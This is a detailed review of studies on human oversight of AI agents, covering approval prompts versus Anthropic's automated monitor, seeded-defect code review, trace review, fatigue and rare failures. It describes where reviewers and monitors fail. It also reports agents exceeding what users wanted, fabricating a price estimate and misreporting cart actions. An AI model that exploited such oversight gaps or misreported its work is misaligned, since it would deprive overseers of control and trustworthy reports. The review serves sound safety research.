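In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial for which it had hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed or refused it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did not run anything harmful.

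The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The range from sampling error alone is about 12% to 16%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated monitor, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

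### What a person would add to the monitor

Anthropic also reported that the monitor blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester refused 6 that the monitor allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (937 − 800, or 143 − 6) and both allowed the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
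| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that already uses the monitor needs to know how often people stop commands that the monitor misses. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. If a command is stopped whenever either the person or the monitor objects, the two together catch 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

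The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the monitor caught, but a smaller share of those it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably hard for both. However, this calculation and the interval treat the 1,053 commands as separate cases. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, both results are less certain than they look.

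The joint catch rate also depends on who makes the final decision. If the monitor's objections went to a person who could overrule them, and that person behaved like the testers, a command would be stopped only when both objected. The joint catch rate would then be 137 of 1,053, or 13%.

The table pairs a tester's judgment of a command with the monitor's separate judgment of the same command. No tester worked behind the monitor, and people might behave differently if they did. They would see fewer prompts, which could make them more attentive, or they might assume that the monitor had already checked everything and read even less.

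People may also be better at catching the monitor's real mistakes than the trial suggests. In its March account, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they agreed to. The testers had little chance to use this advantage because they were working on a study task, not their own project.

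### How far the trial's result can be trusted

Anthropic sells the monitor, commissioned the trial, and published the result in the announcement that made the monitor the default on several plans. A low human catch rate supported that decision. This is no reason to think the counts are wrong, and Anthropic published enough of them for others to work out the full table. But the company controlled choices that affect the result, such as which commands to show and in what setting.

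The setting may have made the testers look worse than developers at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approves a destructive command in a throwaway environment may be inattentive, or may have decided that the command could do no real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

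The testers' skill is also unclear. The announcement's text calls them "professional testers", but the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". In March, the company had described its monitor as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action before approving it. The trial measured the average tester, so it cannot show how well such a careful reviewer would have done.

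Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the trial cannot show whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or whether everyone read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could improve oversight by choosing its reviewers well, but in the second it would have to change the prompts or the workload.

The most serious gap is that Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, d′ would be zero and their refusals would be unrelated to danger. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the rejection rate for all prompts in ordinary use, d′ would be about 0.8. The testers would then be weak at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and strongly inclined to approve. False alarms can be common when people expect threats. Players of a browser game described in scalex.dev's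 *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) blocked one routine clean-up command 45% of the time. Anthropic reported in March that the monitor blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's own staff.

Two smaller studies did measure both rates, and their participants caught far more.

| Study | People | Bad actions shown to each | Bad actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped |
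|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 per session | 13.6% | not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The participants in these two studies were mainly there to review actions, saw few prompts, and met bad actions often. The testers in Anthropic's trial were working on another task and met one bad action without warning, which is closer to how developers encounter prompts at work. The kinds of bad action also differed, so the table does not show which difference mattered most, only that the 13.6% figure does not hold in every setting.

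The trial also doesn't show which step failed. Sabri's design in *Stop Pressing 1* would help show whether people understood the action they approved. Before approving, the person types what they expect the agent to do, and researchers compare this with what it does. They also count how often people flag clean requests.

### Where review is worth asking for

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they do not accept everything the software shows them. The plan is a good point at which to ask for review because it comes before most of the work, describes that work in ordinary language, and concerns something the user is likely to have an opinion about.

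The figure does not show that plan review catches harm, because nobody has established how many rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans users accepted. Users probably reject many plans because they disagree with the direction of the work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for a revision. A plan cannot list every command the agent will run, so a user could approve a sensible plan and still face a harmful action halfway through. To compare plan review with approving actions one at a time, researchers would have to put the same harmful step in a plan and in a permission prompt, then measure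 catches and false alarms for both.

Letting people choose when to be consulted does not solve the problem either. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. These figures do not cover quite the same decisions, because "never" rules blocked actions without a prompt. But participants who set their own rules also blocked less of the agent's overreach overall, by about 20 percentage points.

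## Checking finished work and long records of an agent's steps

An approval prompt shows the reviewer one proposed action. A developer who comes back to a finished repair of the billing software instead has a diff, a list of passed tests and perhaps a long trace of the agent's steps, and nothing marks where something may be wrong. The developer has to decide where to look, produce evidence that would expose a defect (for example, by running the code on an unusual input) and interpret that evidence correctly.

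People can rarely read the full record of an agent's steps, called a trace. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), traces of failed runs by web-searching agents averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers thought unaided reading would be too slow, so a language model suggested likely errors before people labelled each trace. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of traces with marked errors, took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours. A developer who runs several agents at once has far less time to check each one.

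Reviewers who choose what to check may never consider the kind of error that matters. For *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message based on invented personal data, such as a reply to their mother about work, and then compare it with an agent's version that disclosed sensitive information. The survey did not mention privacy until after this comparison. Almost half (48%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure, based on participants' own later ratings, was 15.7% in their drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's message had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent it. Many of these people could recognise a harmful disclosure when the survey pointed it out, but they had been judging the message on its tone and wording.

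### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished code. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, and in each task a coding agent wrote one function. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and in two it failed the checks and a comment named the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they handed the work over once the checks passed and they were satisfied. They saw their results after the first three tasks, one of each kind, before doing the other three.

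One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51.4%), and more proficient programmers did better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but seeing the first results also made people suspicious. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom learn within an hour which defects they missed, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to what an unsuspecting reviewer would catch.

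Both figures also depend heavily on the choice of defects. Nine of 12 participants resolved the refund defect, but only one resolved a defect in a timetable task, where the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" and so merged classes that followed one another without a break. The same people would have looked like capable or almost useless reviewers depending on which of these two defects a study used.

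### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used logs of messages, test runs and edits to reconstruct how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks.

| Stage reached | All 71 tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
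| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

The other 43 tasks ended with the defect still in the code. In 6 of them, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone. In 23, the participant did only generic extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another 5 the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand it. In the last 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. Participants therefore fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%) but recognised 32 (45%), which is the more relevant figure when a reviewer can reject the work without fixing it.

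About two thirds of the failures therefore happened before the participant had tested any particular requirement. Some participants left this work to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that left refunds out of the code may also leave them out of the tests. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this and saw the code fail.

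Participants seem to have understood more of what they found in the second round, though they did not check more often. In tasks where they had produced the evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The gains at the earlier stages were small enough to be due to chance.

Recognising a defect is also hard when someone else supplies the material to judge. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a function's result, and some researchers hope that developers can review these lines instead of the whole program. One assertion in the paper is for a function that looks for two numbers close together in a list. To avoid comparing a number with itself, the assertion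 skips all pairs of equal values, so it also skips pairs of separate entries with the same value.

The programmers identified correct assertions as correct 74% of the time and incorrect ones as incorrect 49% of the time, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If calling an assertion incorrect counts as stopping it, the catch rate is 49% and the false alarm rate is 26%. The programmers were therefore weak at telling good assertions from bad ones (d′ of about 0.6) and leaned towards accepting them (c of about 0.3). Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and to more confidence than no explanation.

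### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more suspicious of the agent's next piece of work. Overall, though, participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those after it. This is a weak test of the effect, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

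Participants resolved silent defects more often when the visible failure was the previous task (12 of 24, or 50%) than when one correct task came in between (1 of 11, or 9.1%). One interpretation is that a single success is enough to make people relax again.

This finding rests on too few cases to be reliable. The 11 tasks came from six people and the 24 from twelve. Even if the tasks were independent, the 95% intervals would run from about 29% to 71% for the larger group and from below 1% to 41% for the smaller one. The two groups also had partly different tasks, although the difference in rates persisted after an adjustment for difficulty. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 12 and 1 make 13 resolved defects but 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive,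 and confirming it would take a larger study that deliberately varies the gap.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Reviewers of longer tasks often judge the agent's method because they cannot check every step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and summaries of them beside screenshots.

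In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the trace recorded that three items were added to a shopping cart when only two had been, and the participant believed the trace.

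The second study gave participants finished runs and three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots as evidence, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may account for part of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two.

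Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can execute a sensible plan badly. To answer the aquarium question, anyone would look up the prices, multiply the daily ones by four visits and subtract. An agent that makes up one of the prices still follows that plan. A summary of the steps leaves out the detail that is wrong, so the reviewer ends up judging whether they would have approached the task the same way.

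A trace also records the steps an agent took, with little sign of the steps it missed, such as a page it should have opened. One participant in the third study said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of people who checked flawed chains of reasoning, omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as they did when the reasoning was sound.

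Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a model's reasoning trace helps people who cannot check the answer themselves. Participants who had finished secondary school judged a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. The 25 people who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% among the 25 who saw only the solution. The two groups rejected similar shares of the wrong answers, about 45% and 47% respectively. Palod and colleagues conclude that such traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The traces helped people recognise right answers but did not help with the reviewer's job of catching wrong ones.

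For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the standard trace for the other four.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
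| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All three intervals are wide. The one for speed includes zero and the one for confidence barely excludes it, so neither effect is certain.

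The new interface seems to have made participants faster and more confident, but it did not help them catch more errors. Counts worked out from the published averages show that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each of the two displays, the standard trace and the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected when they used the standard trace.

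Its green check marks may explain part of the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete also received a check mark.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A reviewer who follows a run live tends to look where the agent is working. This matters on websites that steer visitors into unintended choices, for instance with a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 such sites, each with one manipulation. Twenty-two participants, who did not know the study was about manipulation, did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. They oversaw the agent by watching recordings of it. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

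Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% of the time when they oversaw the agent, averaged over the 16 sites. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their results the rate was higher with oversight in ten tasks, 100% either way in four and lower in two. Each rate for a single task comes from roughly 11 people, so one person shifts it by about nine percentage points.

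These averages do not show how much the reviewer contributed, because the agent was already good at avoiding manipulation. In an earlier phase without reviewers, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, a participant could have passed those 11 tasks by letting the recordings play. The five tasks where the agent asked are a better test of the reviewer. On these, participants avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average when overseeing, compared with 33% when working alone. The rates ranged from 82% for a confusingly worded consent box to 25% for a site that made registration look compulsory.

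Some of this success came from participants' general readiness to stop. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified. They would have ended harmless tasks for the same reason, but the study could not measure this false alarm rate because every site contained a manipulation.

Participants also noticed less manipulation when they oversaw the agent, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which the reviewer concentrates on the agent's actions and overlooks the rest of the page. After the agent had chosen a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did, which left them less attention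 for the website.

### Confidence, activity and eye movements

If Tang and colleagues had asked only what participants noticed, they would have concluded that oversight made people more vulnerable, although it improved the outcome. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that a study of oversight can measure:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully participants believe they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
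- *Behavioural oversight* is what participants visibly did to check, such as inspecting code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and resolved the seeded defect.

Organisations can record the first two during ordinary work, when nobody knows which outputs are wrong, but they can measure effective oversight only when the correct answer is known. The measures available during ordinary work would be useful if they predicted effective oversight, but most of them predicted it poorly.

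Participants' confidence was a very poor guide to whether they had resolved the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 for resolved defects and 4.1 for unresolved ones. Participants did not become better judges of their own work after seeing their results.

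Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the task where they resolved the defect. Participants who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more thoroughly than those who gave themselves low ones, so an employer could not use such ratings to find its most careful reviewers.

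Time spent looks more promising. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to diagnose and repair it, which accounts for some of the extra time. Time is also a poor guide to which tasks are going well. Participants spent longer on the timetable task (8.7 minutes), where one in 12 succeeded, than on the refund task (6.1 minutes), where nine did.

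Counting actions can be misleading. Participants did some extra checking in 92% of the silent-defect tasks but resolved 39% of the defects. When they succeeded, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that treated steady typing as a sign of engagement would have rated the unsuccessful reviews as more engaged.

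Eye movements gave contradictory results. Successful reviews had fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute across all participants, but more among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another. The heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at the code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts, but scanned it in the same pattern. The researchers planted faults to make the review realistic but deliberately did not score whether participants found them, so the extra time may reflect better checking or only curiosity about the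 label.

A reviewer can look at an error without catching it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early research on radiologists who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of their errors, their eyes never settled on the nodule. In about 25%, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers classed as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, they looked for longer and still made the wrong decision. The researchers could tell these cases apart because they knew where each nodule was. Gaze and activity logs can help explain a reviewer's misses in the same way if researchers know where the defect is and record whether the reviewer caught it.

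## Time pressure, fatigue and rare failures

In most of these experiments, participants had a short session, no deadline and plenty of failures to find. A reviewer at work may have to check hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. The resulting strain, loosely called "time pressure" or "fatigue", can come from four different conditions.

- *A deadline* limits the time for one decision. The reviewer may have to answer before finishing the check, and the easiest answer is to accept what the agent proposes.
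- *Volume* is the number of actions one person has to review in a day. No single decision has a limit, but the reviewer has to ration time by reading faster or skipping some actions.
- *Time on watch* is how long the reviewer has gone without a break. Attention can drift even when there is ample time for each action.
- *Rarity* means a low base rate of failures. A reviewer who almost never sees one comes to expect none, and so needs stronger evidence before objecting or gives up looking sooner.

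### Deadlines on single decisions

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which describes the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) say they based the ten seconds on the pace of the fastest person in a pilot test. Participants could still answer late, but the image blurred once three quarters of the time had passed.

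The researchers measured how much weight participants gave the AI's advice by dividing the distance between a person's first and second estimates by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' confidence hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5), so confidence ratings alone would not have revealed the extra reliance.

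This measure counts any movement between the two estimates, so it could rise if hurrying made answers more erratic, even if participants ignored the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with a regression that accounts for the direction of movement, and again found that participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. That makes the result more credible, but it is not a replication because the data come from the same 28 people.

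Participants' average error with the AI's help was 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Both figures are lower than the 13.6 for participants working alone without time pressure, so relying on the AI was often reasonable, but it did harm when the AI was wrong. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and Rosbach and colleagues counted how often participants first put a sample on the correct side of that threshold, then switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. If the researchers had only counted these errors, they would have found no effect of time pressure. The difference in severity is uncertain, since it rests on 19 cases in each condition and has a standard error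 of about 6 points.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI model that was wrong half the time. Each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus, but in one condition participants had to answer within 30 seconds to get it. They took about 20 seconds with this limit and about 30 without it, so they rushed more than they had to, and their accuracy fell slightly.

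Haduong and Smith think the deadline made people rely more on the AI, and one participant described simply accepting its answer when the timer was running. But among participants who also saw a written explanation of the advice, the deadline made people less likely to correct a mistake after good advice and less likely to keep a right answer after bad advice. Heavier reliance should have increased the use of good advice, so careless reading seems a better explanation. The task was also unusual because people can hardly tell fake reviews from genuine ones (about 55% correct), so participants could not rely much on their own judgment.

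Newer work has not settled whether deadlines make people follow AI more. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications with AI tools. It did this to validate a new measure of reliance, assuming that the shorter limit would increase reliance. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants checked an agent's code less when time was limited, but their experiment compared kinds of defect, not time limits. Older experiments with automated aids conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which time pressure increased reliance on the aid and one from 2022 in which it reduced it. None of these experiments set a deadline for approving an agent's actions.

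### How many actions one person can review

Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' real deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each. The same is true of most people who review agents. Suppose a reviewer receives 400 actions a day. Reviewing them takes five hours at 45 seconds each, or about 33 minutes at 5 seconds each. Forty-five seconds is a reasonable amount of time, since Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 39 seconds when they had the agent's full log. But few reviewers have five hours available, so they may spend only a few seconds on each action even if no one imposes a deadline.

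A reviewer with one hour to check 400 actions could spend nine seconds on each, or spend 45 seconds on each of 80 and approve the other 320 unread. If a 45-second check catches 60% of harmful actions and the reviewer picks the 80 at random, the second plan catches 12% of all harmful actions on average. The first plan is better only if a nine-second check catches more than 12%. To choose between them, an organisation needs to know how the share of harmful actions caught changes with the time spent on each action.

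*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

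| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of detailed reviewing as before and handled the growth with quick approvals, although someone can read code carefully and have nothing to say. The share of changes that received no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

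Open-source AI projects from 224 organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that a second person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. The review rate fell below 30% for people who run fleets of agents, but it was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so volume may not fully explain the low rate.

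The share of pull requests later reverted did not rise at the company He and colleagues studied. They reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that reviewers coped. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best remedy. A silent defect may go unnoticed for months, and the team may fix a known one with new code instead. Reverting a change does not undo the leak of a password, and code that works but is hard to maintain causes no reversion. The rate also gives a misspelt label the same weight as a fault that stops customers from paying.

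He and colleagues also looked for repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They call this evidence only suggestive because they could not tell whether the fixes concerned the same files. Reversions per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the share of pull requests that were reverted stayed low because the number of pull requests grew faster.

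Even a perfect count of the defects that got through would not be enough to measure how well the reviewers did. If the agents' defect rate fell from 2% to 1.25% while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 20%, the share of changes that were defective and got through would stay at 1%. The company also introduced automated review during these months, which may have caught defects that people missed.

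### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having observers watch a pointer move in regular steps around a clock face and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on soldiers' attention, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

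As Klein and Feltmate recount in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In many experiments, observers became more reluctant to report a signal (c rose) but could distinguish signals from other events as well as before (d′ stayed the same). According to the National Academies chapter, sensitivity falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with rapid events or faint signals. Klein and Feltmate suggest a third possibility, that observers stop attending for part of the session. They then report fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms, which looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The reviewer in the earlier example, who inspects only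 every second action, produces the same pattern.

These experiments most resemble watching an agent's run live, because the signal appears only briefly, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Reviewing code is also more complex than watching a pointer, and complexity has had inconsistent effects. In one experiment with three displays, detection began to decline almost immediately. In others, observers monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

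The main evidence on fatigue in overseeing AI agents comes from Anthropic's trial, where the catch rate was lower late in a session, as measured in prompts instead of minutes. Many other studies are too short to detect a decline. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), for example, acknowledges that its participants checked an automated grading tool only briefly and without direct time pressure.

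### When failures are rare

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for forbidden objects. When they cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across many tasks, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30–40% when researchers change only the frequency of targets.

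Trained people also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common.

Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change in criterion, and signal detection theory shows why a sensible person might make that change. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.5, regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best criterion is then

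c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all actions are harmful, c is 0, and the reviewer catches 89% of them with a false alarm rate of 11%. If 1% are harmful, c is 1.8, and the same reviewer catches 28% with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The reviewer makes fewer mistakes in total but lets most of the harmful actions through. In oversight, a miss usually costs more than a false alarm. If it costs 99 times as much, the best criterion at a base rate of 1% is 0 again. An organisation would have to make that cost matter to the reviewer, who otherwise mostly experiences the cost of interrupting work.

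Feedback affects how far people shift their criterion. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right. This feedback constantly confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Feedback that emphasised misses made people less reluctant. At work, reviewers quickly hear complaints about unnecessary refusals but may never learn that an action they approved was harmful. This probably makes them more reluctant to object, though these experiments did not test that.

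The low-prevalence effect also has causes other than a change in criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Participants received no feedback, which may have kept the change in criterion small and so increased the share of the effect explained by mind wandering.

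Mind wandering also made people slower to decide that a display had no target. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes treating shorter reviews with unchanged approval rates as a warning sign. This check could identify hurried reviewers but miss distracted ones, because their reviews may take longer.

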